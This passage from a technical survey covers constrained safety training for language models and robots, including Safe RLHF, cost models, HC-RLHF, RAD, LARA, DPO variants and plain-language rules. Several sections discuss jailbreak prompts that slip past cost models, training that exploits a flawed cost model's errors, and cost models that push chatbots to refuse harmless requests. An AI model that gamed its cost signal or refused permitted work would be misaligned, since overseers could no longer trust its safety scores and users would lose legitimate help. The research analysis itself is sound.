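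In the harmlessness rankings, a safe answer must rank above an unsafe one. The rankings therefore add information about the order of two answers only when both have the same safety label.

The same group later published a second dataset in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), with 265,000 answers to 44,600 prompts and 166,800 preference judgements. Language models wrote more than three quarters of the prompts. A team of 28 annotators worked with an AI system, which was GPT-4 according to *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025).

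PKU-SafeRLHF has 19 categories of harm and grades unsafe answers by severity. A person can deal with minor harm alone, while moderate harm needs help from professionals or the government. Severe harm affects whole groups and needs a national or international response. The grades mostly measure scale, so an answer that could lead to one person's death may count as moderate.

The researchers used the severity grades to train a filter for harmful content. They still trained the cost model on plain safe-or-unsafe labels, although Papadimitriou and Brown's margins could use information like these grades. In a separate check, people graded answers for safety, and the cost model's zero point fell between grades 3 and 4, the same boundary the annotators used to separate safe from unsafe answers. This is evidence that labels can put the zero point in the right place.

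Researchers still use the data, though not always to train a cost model. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses a 10,000-item version with Alpaca-7B. *Suan* (2026) uses the safety labels to pair preferred answers with rejected ones, then trains the language model directly on these pairs.

### Do separate questions help?

Pairs of annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on harmlessness when they judged the two separately. When Dai and colleagues asked for a single overall preference about the same kind of answers, agreement was 61.7%. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so the difference is larger than it looks. In spot checks, the research team approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but less than 80% of the combined ones.

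However, asking about helpfulness and harmlessness separately doesn't guarantee high agreement. BeaverTails also did this, and its annotators agreed on 62.4% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.9% of harmlessness comparisons, about the same as Dai and colleagues found with a single question. They agreed much more often, 81.7% of the time, on whether an answer was safe. Agreement evidently also depends on the answers, the instructions and the annotators' training.

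Low agreement also limits how accurate a cost model can appear. Suppose that for each pair of answers, 79% of annotators would pick the same one. Two annotators would then agree $0.79^2 + 0.21^2$, or about 67%, of the time, and a model that always picks the majority's choice would match a single annotator 79% of the time. If some pairs are clearer than others, the same 67% agreement implies a maximum accuracy below 79%. So if the test data consist of individual judgements like these, the cost model's 74% to 76% accuracy is close to the best possible score.

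Separate judgements also led to better models, but the size of the improvement depended on the data. In the BeaverTails test, Safe RLHF beat training on a combined preference by 14 percentage points on harmlessness and 21 on helpfulness. With PKU-SafeRLHF, its advantage on harmlessness was 0.4, 5.4 and 5.7 points for three generations of Alpaca, and between 3 and 6 points on helpfulness. The models with separate judgements also had a cost model and a multiplier, so these comparisons are better evidence for the whole method than for separate judgements alone.

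### Images

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that answer questions about images. Plain safety labels were less consistent because annotators paid attention to different parts of an image. To address this, the researchers added grades of minor, moderate and severe harm.

The cost model needed more data than the reward model. With 5,000 comparisons, the reward model ranked 82.2% of pairs correctly, while the cost model ranked 54.5% correctly, barely better than chance. With 15,000, the cost model reached 79.3%, and doubling that amount added only one more percentage point.

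Training was also less stable. Ordinary updates to the multiplier could make the model collapse, so the researchers capped it. In a typical run, the multiplier quickly rose to the cap and stayed there while harmful answers became rarer, then oscillated, and finally fell towards zero. With one of the models, win rates were about 70% for both qualities, almost regardless of the multiplier's starting value. Results depended far more on the choice of weight when it was fixed, and extreme fixed weights produced gibberish.

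Across three models and five benchmarks, GPT-4o rated the Safe RLHF-V version safer than the original in 53% to 85% of comparisons and more helpful in 58% to 87%. Training for safety alone can produce much safer answers. On the dataset's own benchmark, one model won 96% of safety comparisons when trained only for safety, and 58% when trained with Safe RLHF-V.

### Robots and agents

Robots that follow spoken or written instructions now often run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and text into movements. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), SafeVLA trains such a model to maximise its task reward under several cost limits, one for each safety requirement. *SafeDojo* (2026) has the robot practise in a learned simulation that estimates both reward and cost. It adjusts a multiplier when the average cost of the worst moments exceeds the limit.

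These methods resemble Safe RLHF more in their constrained training than in where their judgements come from. In SafeVLA, engineers define the unsafe conditions and build the costs from them, rather than learning a cost function from people's rankings of the robot's behaviour. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), a model that interprets images and text supplies some of the judgements. The multiplier's update uses that model's average negative score, but the constraint still uses the cost from the environment.

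*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that limiting the average cost still allows occasional critical violations, and that free-form judgements from a vision-language model are too noisy and inconsistent for stable training. It instead learns which states a robot can no longer safely recover from, and overrides the task only in those states.

Safe RLHF in its current form is harder to apply to software agents because it evaluates a single answer to a single question. Dai and colleagues leave even multi-turn conversations to future work. An agent that deletes files or sends emails can do harm through a series of steps that each look fine, so people would have to judge whole runs. As in RLSF, training the cost model would then require working out which steps caused the harm.

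## Does keeping the average cost under a limit make a language model safe?

Safe RLHF limits only the average cost of a model's answers, though ideally no answer would have a cost above zero. Suppose a model gives ten answers, nine with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of +10. The average is −0.8, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though one answer in ten is harmful. The Lagrange multiplier then falls, so training puts less weight on avoiding the harmful answer.

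Lowering the cost of a harmless answer from −2 to −4 also improves the average as much as lowering the cost of a harmful one from +2 to 0, although only the second change prevents any harm. A stricter limit doesn't solve this. Dai and colleagues used a limit of −3 in their later rounds, but nine answers at −4.5 and one at +10 would still average below it.

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, write the stricter aim as $c(x,y) \le 0$ for every prompt $x$ and every answer $y$ that the model might give. They consider this too hard to solve with neural networks, so they too limit the average cost. A language model gives almost every string of words a nonzero probability, so even a very safe model would break the per-answer limit if it were taken literally.

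### Checking the average on new prompts

The average that developers measure during training may also differ from the model's real average. To deal with this, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test to Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside before training. During training, it limits the average cost plus $K$ times the standard deviation, to leave a margin. It then runs the trained model on the prompts it set aside and calculates an upper bound on the average cost:

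$$U = \bar c + \frac{s}{\sqrt m}\, t$$

Here $\bar c$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the costs of $m$ test answers. The factor $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and makes the chance that the true average cost exceeds $U$ at most $\delta$. If $U$ is over the limit, HC-RLHF returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

In the example with nine answers at −2 and one at +10, the bound is about 0.9 for $\delta = 0.1$, so the model fails. With 100 test answers in the same proportions, the bound is about −0.3 and the model passes, although one answer in ten is still harmful. The larger test only makes the estimate of the average more certain. The training constraint is more useful here because it penalises spread, and the example meets it only if $K$ is at most 0.22.

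The guarantee assumes that the average of the test costs follows a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation if disasters are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a cost of 3,000 and the rest have a cost of −2. The true average is about 1, but there is a 90% chance that 100 test answers don't include a disaster. They would all have a cost of −2, and the model would pass. Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that doesn't need normality, but it requires a known bound on the costs.

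In 30 trials with a small model and $\delta = 0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned a model over the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 4%. Every candidate passed the final test, so the trials don't show how well the test rejects models over the limit. In another experiment, with one trial for each of five limits, Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. GPT-4 also compared answers to 100 prompts and judged HC-RLHF's less harmful in 46% and more harmful in 29%.

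A more basic problem is that the cost model in these experiments learned only from comparisons, without safety labels, so its zero point is arbitrary. Even if the test shows with 90% confidence that a language model is under the limit, no one has established that answers under the limit are safe.

### Limiting the whole distribution of costs

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's costs with those of a reference model, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), aims for first-order stochastic dominance, which means that the new model is no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given level of cost. The arbitrary zero point doesn't matter, because adding the same constant to both models' costs leaves the comparison unchanged.

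Suppose half of the reference model's answers have a cost of −1 and the other half have a cost of +3, for an average of 1. The new model is the one with nine answers at −2 and one at +10. Its average is lower, but it is more likely to give an answer with a cost above 3, so it fails the dominance test.

Full dominance is difficult to train for, so RAD uses a weaker constraint:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)_+ \, dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

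A share $q$ of the answers have a cost at or below $Q(q)$, $w$ weights each part of the distribution, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. The plus sign sets negative differences to zero, so the constraint adds up the improvements where the new model is better and ignores the parts where it is worse.

With equal weights, the improvement in the example is 2.5, so the model meets a requirement of 2 despite the answer with a cost of +10. If all the weight is on the worst tenth of answers, the improvement is 0 and the model fails. But if all the weight is on the worst fifth, the improvement is 2.5 again, even though the average cost of that fifth has risen from 3 to 4.

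RAD's guarantee excludes such cases because it assumes that the new model is nowhere worse than the reference model. Under that assumption, the weighted cost falls by at least $\kappa$. Chittepu and colleagues report that the assumption is typically close to true by the end of training. The table shows results for a model with 3 billion parameters. HarmBench is a set of harmful prompts that were not used in training, and GPT-4o-mini compared the answers.

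| Training | Safe answers, according to the cost model | HarmBench, against Safe RLHF: less harmful / more harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55% | 11.5% / 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% / 39.8% |
| RAD, weight near one point of the distribution | 88% | 39.6% / 31.8% |
| RAD, weight on the worst answers only | 97% | 28.6% / 24.9% |
| RAD, weights rising towards the worst (power) | 96% | 30.4% / 20.7% |

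RAD with equal weights mostly controls the average, so it makes sense that it did about as well as Safe RLHF. Putting weight on the worst answers produced more safe answers, but the model with weight only on the worst had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF. The middle column comes from the same cost model that guided the training. On HarmBench, which used a separate judge, the advantage of the rising weights is fairly clear. The small lead in the row above is within the variation between the three training runs.

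### A fixed penalty on the excess

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is over the limit. If $J_R$ is the average reward and $J_C$ the average cost, training maximises

$$J_R - \lambda \max(0,\; J_C - d)$$

They prove that the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. For example, if rewards are between 0 and 5, a penalty weight of 50 keeps the excess to at most 0.1. The proof requires that rewards are never negative. If they can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, the weight has to be twice as large.

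The theorem is about the average cost, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge, so nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of +10 would incur no penalty. But their cost model makes it harder for safe answers to offset unsafe ones, because its costs lie between 0 and 1. With an average limit of 0.1, at most 20% of answers can have a cost above 0.5.

In practice, they chose the penalty weight by trial. With a weight of 30, every answer in their test scored as safe, but many became much less helpful. With a weight that varied between 3 and 10, the model still gave many unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request as something innocent, such as role-play.

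People judged the final model's answers less harmful than those of Safe RLHF's model on 677 of 1,172 prompts and more harmful on 455. Pandit and colleagues changed both the penalty and the cost model, and they leave it to future work to measure how much each contributed.

### Choosing among finished answers

A penalty can also apply to each answer separately, after the model has written it. In Best-of-N sampling, the model writes $N$ answers to a prompt, and a scoring rule selects one. Pandit and colleagues score each answer by its reward minus a penalty for any cost over the limit. If at least one answer's cost is under the limit and the penalty is large enough, the selected answer's cost can't exceed the limit by more than $\epsilon$.

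This guarantee covers individual answers, but only if at least one candidate is safe. A model that gives harmful answers at random one time in ten will almost never give ten in a row, but if it always gives harmful answers to one prompt in ten, drawing more candidates won't help with those prompts. With ten candidates, more than 90% of the selected answers were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF.

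*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of selection to avoid retraining the language model. Its method, LARA, uses several answers to each of a small set of prompts to estimate which multiplier would bring the average cost down to the limit. Raising the multiplier never increases the average cost, so a binary search finds the right value quickly. LARA then scores each new answer by its reward minus the multiplier times its cost.

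Suppose a model gives answer A (reward 1, cost −2) and answer B (reward 3, cost 4) equally often. LARA's calibration multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A larger $\beta$ keeps the adjusted model closer to the original. With $\beta = 1$ and a cost limit of 0, $\lambda$ is about 0.45. The adjusted model would still give the harmful answer B a third of the time, because that makes the average cost exactly 0. Best-of-N selection with the same $\lambda$ is more cautious in this case. It scores each answer by $r-\lambda c$, which gives A 1.9 and B 1.2, so it picks A whenever A is among the candidates.

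In tests with Best-of-N, the average cost exceeded the limit with smaller multipliers. Larger ones kept it under the limit but made the answers less helpful than they needed to be. LARA can also steer a model word by word, but Chittepu and colleagues call this a heuristic because the calculation applies only to complete answers. Best-of-N balanced helpfulness and cost better than the other methods that don't retrain the model, but Safe RLHF, which does retrain it, did better.

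### Training without a reinforcement learning loop

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) retrains the language model without a reward model or reinforcement learning. When training balances reward against drift from the original model, developers can work out the rewards from the best model's probabilities. If one answer has a higher reward than another, its probability rises more, by an amount that depends on the difference in reward. Developers can therefore fit the Bradley-Terry model to people's choices by adjusting the language model directly.

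Training under a cost limit would ideally use comparisons based on reward minus weighted cost, but people judge helpfulness and harm separately. According to Du and colleagues, constrained DPO therefore trains reward and cost models and uses them to produce new comparisons. SafeDPO keeps the original comparisons but reverses a pair if the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe. It trains only one model, while Safe RLHF trains three.

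Du and colleagues' own method, primal-dual DPO, trains two. It first trains a model $\pi_r$ for helpfulness alone. It then trains the final model $\pi$ on the harm comparisons, using

$$P(y_1 \text{ is more harmful}) = \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_r(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The more harmful answer should be less likely in the final model than in the helpful model. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, if one answer's cost is 1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other answer falls by a factor of about 22,000.

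Unlike Safe RLHF, the two-model version fits on a single graphics processor with 96 GB of memory. It scored better than Beaver-v3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, but worse on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set. Safe RLHF's own reward and cost models scored both, which may have helped Beaver-v3. Pandit and colleagues had human judges compare their model with P-SACPO, another direct method. The judges saw no difference in harmlessness in 948 of 1,172 cases.

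HC-RLHF, RAD, LARA and the fixed-penalty method all have guarantees about the learned cost, but Du and colleagues' theorem bounds the average of the true cost, the one behind people's judgements. The algorithm estimates this cost by asking many people whether each answer in a sample is safe, then converting the share who say yes into a cost with the Bradley-Terry formula.

This guarantee holds only if people judge as the Bradley-Terry model assumes and the comparisons cover the answers the language model might give. The proof also treats every combination of prompt and answer as unrelated to the others, so the bound grows with the number of possible combinations, which for ordinary text is far more than anyone could label. The versions that Du and colleagues tested leave out the step of asking people new questions. One uses a fixed multiplier, and the other updates the multiplier using an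 existing cost model. Even the full guarantee wouldn't cover harms that people fail to notice.

### Optimising against a flawed cost model

A cost model that is right on most answers can still be a poor guide for training, because training and selection both favour answers whose cost it underestimates. Suppose half of a language model's answers to some prompt are harmful, and the cost model wrongly passes 2% of those. Each answer then has a 1% chance of being harmful and passing. The chance of at least one such answer is about 10% among ten candidates and 63% among 100. If harmful answers to this prompt earn the highest reward, Best-of-N will select one whenever at least one passes.

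Pandit and colleagues analyse this problem mathematically. Their bound on the effect of errors in the reward and cost models grows with the number of candidates. They suggest choosing a candidate at random instead, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked, which makes the choice less sensitive to those errors.

They also provide some evidence on whether training exploited their own cost model's mistakes. The cost model marked 786 of 1,000 answers from Safe RLHF's model as safe, and human experts judged 72 of those (9%) unsafe. It marked 898 answers from the model trained against it as safe, and the experts judged 56 of those (6%) unsafe. If training had exploited the cost model's mistakes, we would expect the second percentage to be higher than the first.

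The LARA experiments are less reassuring. Safe RLHF's cost model rated answers selected without a safety penalty as highly harmful, and those selected with LARA's multiplier as much safer. But GPT-4o-mini gave both sets nearly the same harmlessness scores. Chittepu and colleagues think GPT-4o-mini confuses helpfulness with harmlessness, because its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scores from the reward and cost models. Alternatively, the learned cost may have fallen without much change in actual harm. Human ratings of the same answers would help decide between these explanations.

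### When the prompts change

The average cost depends on what users ask. Suppose a model's average cost is −2 on ordinary prompts and +6 on jailbreaks. It meets a limit of 0 as long as jailbreaks make up no more than a quarter of the prompts, but an attacker can send only jailbreaks. HC-RLHF's guarantee explicitly assumes that the prompts stay the same after training. Chittepu and colleagues point out that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection and that harmful prompts may become more common.

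Pandit and colleagues tried 120 new jailbreak prompts. Their cost model rated 98 of the answers from Safe RLHF's model as unsafe, compared with 14 from their own language model. The difference is large, but they had trained the cost model on jailbreak examples and had also used it to train their language model. They expect new kinds of jailbreak to succeed.

LARA has a similar weakness if its calibration prompts are unrepresentative. Chittepu and colleagues suggest recalculating the multiplier on many random resamples of the prompts and using one of the higher values. This accounts for chance variation among the prompts, but not for a type of attack that none of them contains.

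### Refusing harmless requests

A cost model can also give harmless answers a high cost, and the language model may then learn to refuse reasonable requests. Pandit and colleagues argue that Safe RLHF's cost model overestimates the cost of safe answers partly because it learns from comparisons. When an annotator compares two safe answers, training raises the cost of the slightly worse one. Five answers give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, and in their worked example this imbalance pushes a safe answer's cost to about 0.1, just inside the unsafe range.

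However, the training loss as written in Safe RLHF includes the labels of both answers every time it includes a comparison, so comparisons don't outnumber the labels. With one label for each comparison, the best cost for the answer in the example is −0.45, which is on the safe side.

Their other explanation is that the cost model reacts to alarming words. For example, it gave an unsafe score to an answer that refused to help with social engineering and called it dangerous and unethical. They trained their own cost model on 2,500 labelled answers, including safe ones with sensitive terms, and used no comparisons.

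They tested both cost models on answers to XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process. On the answers from Safe RLHF's model, their cost model scored 0.91 and Safe RLHF's scored 0.07, where 1 is best. The experts' verdicts scored 0.89.

Sensitivity to certain words may not fully explain a score as low as 0.07. Safe RLHF's cost model rejected nearly every answer, including most of the correct refusals, which suggests that its zero point was in the wrong place for these answers. It had classified most answers correctly in Dai and colleagues' own tests.

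Its strictness doesn't seem to have made the language model refuse much more often. The experts found that Safe RLHF's model responded appropriately to 221 of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 225 for Pandit and colleagues' model. One possible reason is that the language model gains little by refusing if refusals also get a high cost.

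## What can rules written in plain language do that labels and comparisons cannot?

Suppose the hospital turns a storage corridor into a ward. The night nurse has always marked the cart's runs through that corridor safe, so a cost model trained on her judgements will keep rating them safe until she has judged enough new runs. The rule "do not disturb patients" applies from the ward's first night. A ward manager can also read the rule, argue about it and add an exception for emergencies, which nobody can do with a neural network's weights.

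But training needs a cost for every state and action, and a written rule doesn't provide one. A person or program has to decide what the rule forbids in each situation the cart encounters.

### Turning a rule into a map

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, trained a network to interpret rules written in plain language. They used HazardWorld, a set of simple simulated worlds that includes a grid with lava, water and grass. Budgetary rules cap the number of visits to a hazard, and relational rules set a minimum distance from it. Sequential rules depend on what the agent has already done, such as "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass."

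The network, a constraint interpreter, takes the rule and the 7-by-7 patch of squares around the agent. It outputs a mask, which marks the squares that the rule makes costly, and the number of visits the rule allows. For "step on lava at most five times", the mask should mark the lava and the number should be 5. For sequential rules, the network also stores where the agent has been, so it can, for example, leave water unmarked until the agent has walked on grass.

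A rule written in plain language can supply both the cost function and the cost limit. Comparisons alone can't supply a limit, and RLSF relies on engineers to set it. Rules are also easy to combine. When the agent has to follow two at once, Yang and colleagues add the two rules' masks without retraining anything.

The interpreter learned from the trajectories of a random policy, with the correct masks and numbers computed from the true cost function. The agent then learned its task using only the interpreter's predictions as costs. In the final test, the rules were worded differently and the rewards had changed, so a key that earned the agent 3 points in training now lost it 3 points. The agent earned up to 11 times as much reward as the alternatives in the paper and reduced violations by a factor of up to 1.8.

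However, the new wordings expressed constraints from the same set as before. Online workers wrote the rules, including 984 for the grid, but the researchers told each worker which hazard to mention and what number or earlier event to include. The test therefore shows that the interpreter could handle paraphrases, but not that it could handle a new kind of rule or that people would have thought of the right rules themselves.

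### Comparing the rule with a description of the scene

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, removed the need for a true cost function. GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, first boils the rule down to a short, clear statement. A script describes the agent's current situation in words. A smaller language model then converts the statement and the description into lists of numbers, $h_c$ and $h_o$, that represent their meanings, and the cost is

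$$\hat c = 1 \;\text{ if } \cos(h_c, h_o) > T, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The cosine is close to 1 when the two texts have similar meanings. The threshold $T$ was 0.4 in a grid world and 0.55 in a task with a simulated robot. For the rule "keep out of the wards at night", the description "the cart is in a ward at night" should score above the threshold and "the cart is in the lift" below it.

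In the grid world, this procedure caught 98.0% of violations, and 89.8% of the violations it flagged were real. The smaller model had extra training on pairs of rules, which taught it to give similar numbers to rules that forbid the same thing. Without that training, the procedure caught 86.6% of violations. Shortening the rules with GPT-3.5 also helped. In a harder layout, agents broke the rule 3.2 times per episode with this step and 6.8 times without it.

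Lou and colleagues also tried asking language models directly whether the agent had broken the rule. GPT-3.5 did badly, and GPT-4 did much better but still worse than the similarity method. Both models are several generations old, so this result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

The descriptions remain a weak point. Lou and colleagues generated them with a script that filled in templates, which include only what their author chose to mention. If the cart's script reports its position but not its noise, a language model can't infer from the description that the motor is waking people. The method also uses similarity in meaning as a stand-in for violation, which can cause false alarms. "The cart has stopped just outside the ward" is close in meaning to the forbidden situation, even though the cart is obeying the rule. Lou and colleagues suspect that such false alarms are why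 their agents sometimes broke fewer rules than agents trained with the true cost.

### Rules about a whole run

Some rules can't be checked by looking at a single moment. *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a rule against driving after drinking wine, where each action is harmless without the other. Its method, the Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator (TTCT), compares the rule with everything the agent has done so far.

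TTCT uses one network to turn a run into a list of numbers and another to do the same for the rule. Training brings the two lists closer together when the run breaks the rule and pushes them apart when it doesn't. It also pushes the rule's list away from the list for the part of the run before the violation. If the similarity between the run's list and the rule's list passes a threshold, the cost is 1. On test data, TTCT caught 98.2% of violations, but about a fifth of its alarms were false.

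A cost that arrives only at the moment of violation is hard to learn from. Suppose the hospital tells the cart not to enter the maternity ward after it has been in the isolation ward. The visit to the isolation ward costs nothing, and then the maternity door costs 1, so the policy gets no hint that the first visit created the risk. TTCT therefore assigns smaller costs to earlier steps. It predicts a total $\hat C(y)$ for each rule $y$ and trains the step costs $\hat c_t$ to add up to it, by minimising

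$$\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \hat c_t - \hat C(y)\Big)^2$$

where $T$ is the step at which the violation happens. Steps that bring the run closer in meaning to the rule get more weight. In a published example with the rule "After you touch lava, don't step on grass!", the steps onto lava received relatively high costs, even though the rule allows them.

The network predicts both sides of that equation, so neither comes from a measured cost. The step costs are best read as hints about which steps matter, and their size has no meaning outside the method.

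The table shows the share of episodes in which agents broke a rule. The two figures in each pair come from the same training algorithm, one with the true cost at the moment of violation and the other with TTCT's costs.

| Task and training algorithm | True cost | TTCT |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, Lagrange multiplier | 61% | 28% |
| Grid, smoothed multiplier | 40% | 28% |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 58% | 48% |
| Robot, Lagrange multiplier | 26% | 19% |
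| Robot, smoothed multiplier | 35% | 11% |
| Robot, FOCOPS | 41% | 10% |

Agents that ignored the rules broke them in 88% of episodes on the grid and 32% in the robot task, so two of the algorithms did worse with the true cost than with no cost. This suggests that the sparse signal was the main difficulty. An ablation by Dong and colleagues supports this. When they removed the costs for earlier steps, TTCT's violation rate on the grid rose from 28% to 56%, close to the 61% with the true cost. TTCT's advantage therefore comes from spreading the cost over the steps of a run, and a hand-written cost that did the same might perform as well.

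Even the best grid agents broke a rule in more than a quarter of episodes. As in Lou and colleagues' work, a script generated the texts from templates, but here the texts described what had happened in random runs.

Dong and colleagues also applied TTCT, without further training, to a new grid where a wall of lava with one gap separates the agent from its reward. Agents trained there with TTCT's costs broke the rules about as rarely as agents trained with the true cost. The layout was new, but lava had been one of the hazards in the original grid. In the hospital, this would be like moving the cart to another floor with the same kinds of wards.

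### Rules as code, and judges that use images

More recent work often lets a large language model do the interpreting. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation* is one example.

Engineers describe the cost and the agent's observations in plain language, and a language model writes a short program that returns 1 for unsafe observations and 0 for safe ones. The prompt in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) also includes an instruction to be a little conservative, so that near misses can count as unsafe.

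For the cart, such a program might return 1 between 22:00 and 6:00 whenever the cart is within 12 metres of a ward. The ward manager can then ask why the distance is 12 metres, which nobody could ask of a learned cost model. But the reason may only be that the language model picked a plausible number. Like the templates, the program is also limited by its inputs.

A model that judges violations directly from camera images could remove some of those limits. An easy way to try this is to use CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a caption. The safety score is the image's match to captions of safe scenes minus its match to captions of dangerous ones. In a simulated racing task, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, found that this kind of score dropped about 20 steps before a collision, so it appeared to predict collisions.

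The drop in the score was mostly not a response to danger. It was large when obstacles were far away and too small to distinguish from zero when they were near. Negating the safe captions made almost no difference, whereas captions about unrelated scenes reversed the effect. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the score mainly measures how much the image looks like a racing car on a track. A car that is about to crash has often already turned away from the track, so the score falls because the image looks less like that scene. Rules depend heavily on the word "not", so a score that hardly changes under negation can't represent them.

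Good results after training are also inconclusive. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced the score's confidence with a constant, the trained policies had about as few catastrophes as with the original confidence. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, a CLIP signal reduced catastrophes by 12.2 percentage points in a hard driving setting but increased them in an easy one.

Larger models that answer questions about images do better, but they still miss many violations. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tested 11 of them on pictures of a robot arm, asking whether it had broken a rule about avoiding certain objects. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly classified 95.2% of the safe pictures but caught only 56.4% of the violations. GPT-5.5 caught 52.8%. Four models caught fewer than 2% because they labeled almost every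 picture safe. If training relied on models like these to detect violations, the Lagrange multiplier would fall while the true cost was still over the limit.

### Enforcing a rule while the system runs

A written rule can also constrain a policy after training. Tabbara and colleagues built a filter that checks each movement a robot arm is about to make. A network takes the camera images, the rule and the proposed movement, and estimates the closest the arm would come to breaking the rule afterwards, even if it then moved as safely as possible. If that is too close, the filter substitutes a safer movement.

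In one task, the arm had to move a block without hitting the objects named in the rule. The filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 76% to 46%, but the arm completed the task in only 40% of runs, down from 100%. In a separate test, Tabbara and colleagues deliberately steered the arm towards an object. The arm touched the object named in the rule 26% of the time and an unnamed object 74% of the time, so the wording had an effect. For objects that were not in the filter's training data, the figures were 52% and 60%, so most of that difference disappeared.

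They also gave the filter a rule about a cube of a certain colour when the scene contained only cylinders. In 64% of runs, the arm went by the colour and picked up the blocks in the intended order. Somebody who had confused the names of the two shapes would want this, but somebody who had described the wrong scene would want the arm to stop.

Putting the rule in the system's instructions would be simpler, but the system can still break it. *MetaAct* (2026) compares rules given as text with the same rules given as executable constraints, which block a forbidden action before it happens. In SciWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, the text lowered the agent's score by 0.15 and the executable version raised it by 10.15. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the executable version raised the score by 8.01 points, while the text had no clear effect. Executable rules cut the violation rate to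 1% in the shop and to zero in the science tasks. This works when a program can recognise a forbidden action in advance, which is probably possible for "do not buy without checking the price" but probably not for "do not disturb patients".

### Rules for chatbots

A chatbot's behaviour is already text, so nobody has to write a description of the scene. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) proposes the direct equivalent of the robot methods, a function that maps a rule such as "Do not reveal private data" to a cost that training keeps under a limit. AI companies' published methods use rules somewhat differently.

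DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow is an early example. Its developers split the requirements for good dialogue into rules, such as "Do not pretend to have a human identity", and asked raters about each one separately (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022)).

Under a written rule, a rater had to decide whether the chatbot Sparrow had claimed to be human, not whether it was harmful in general. According to DeepMind (2022), people who tried to trick Sparrow got it to break a rule 8% of the time, about a third of the rate for the original model.

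People used Sparrow's rules to decide what to look for, but they still had to make the judgements themselves. According to *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), Sparrow's developers collected more than 14,000 annotated conversations and trained a second reward model to detect violations of a given rule. That model did much the same job as a cost model.

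Anthropic's Constitutional AI has a language model compare answers according to a list of written principles, then trains a reward model on those comparisons along with data from people. Mu and colleagues object that principles like "choose the response that is less harmful" leave the model to decide what counts as harmful. They also think that turning a rule into a set of comparisons can lose some of its content.

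### How rule-based rewards work

Mu and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, put the rules into the reward itself. They start from two documents. A content policy defines which requests are unsafe, and a behaviour policy sets out how the chatbot should respond to each kind. The researchers break these down into propositions, which are simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model acts as the grader. Its prompt describes the policies, and it answers yes or no to each proposition. The total reward for an answer $c$ to a prompt $p$ is

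$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is usually the grader's probability that proposition $i$ is true, and $w_i$ is its weight.

The rules rank the possible answers, and the weights have to reproduce that ranking. Suppose a user asks for help with a crime. The best answer is a polite refusal, a refusal that lectures the user is worse, and an answer that complies is worst. The helpfulness model prefers them in the opposite order. With a weight of −1.2 on criticising the user and −3 on complying, the totals come out right:

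| Answer | Helpfulness | Adjustment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 1.2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Complies | 2.0 | −3.0 | −1 |

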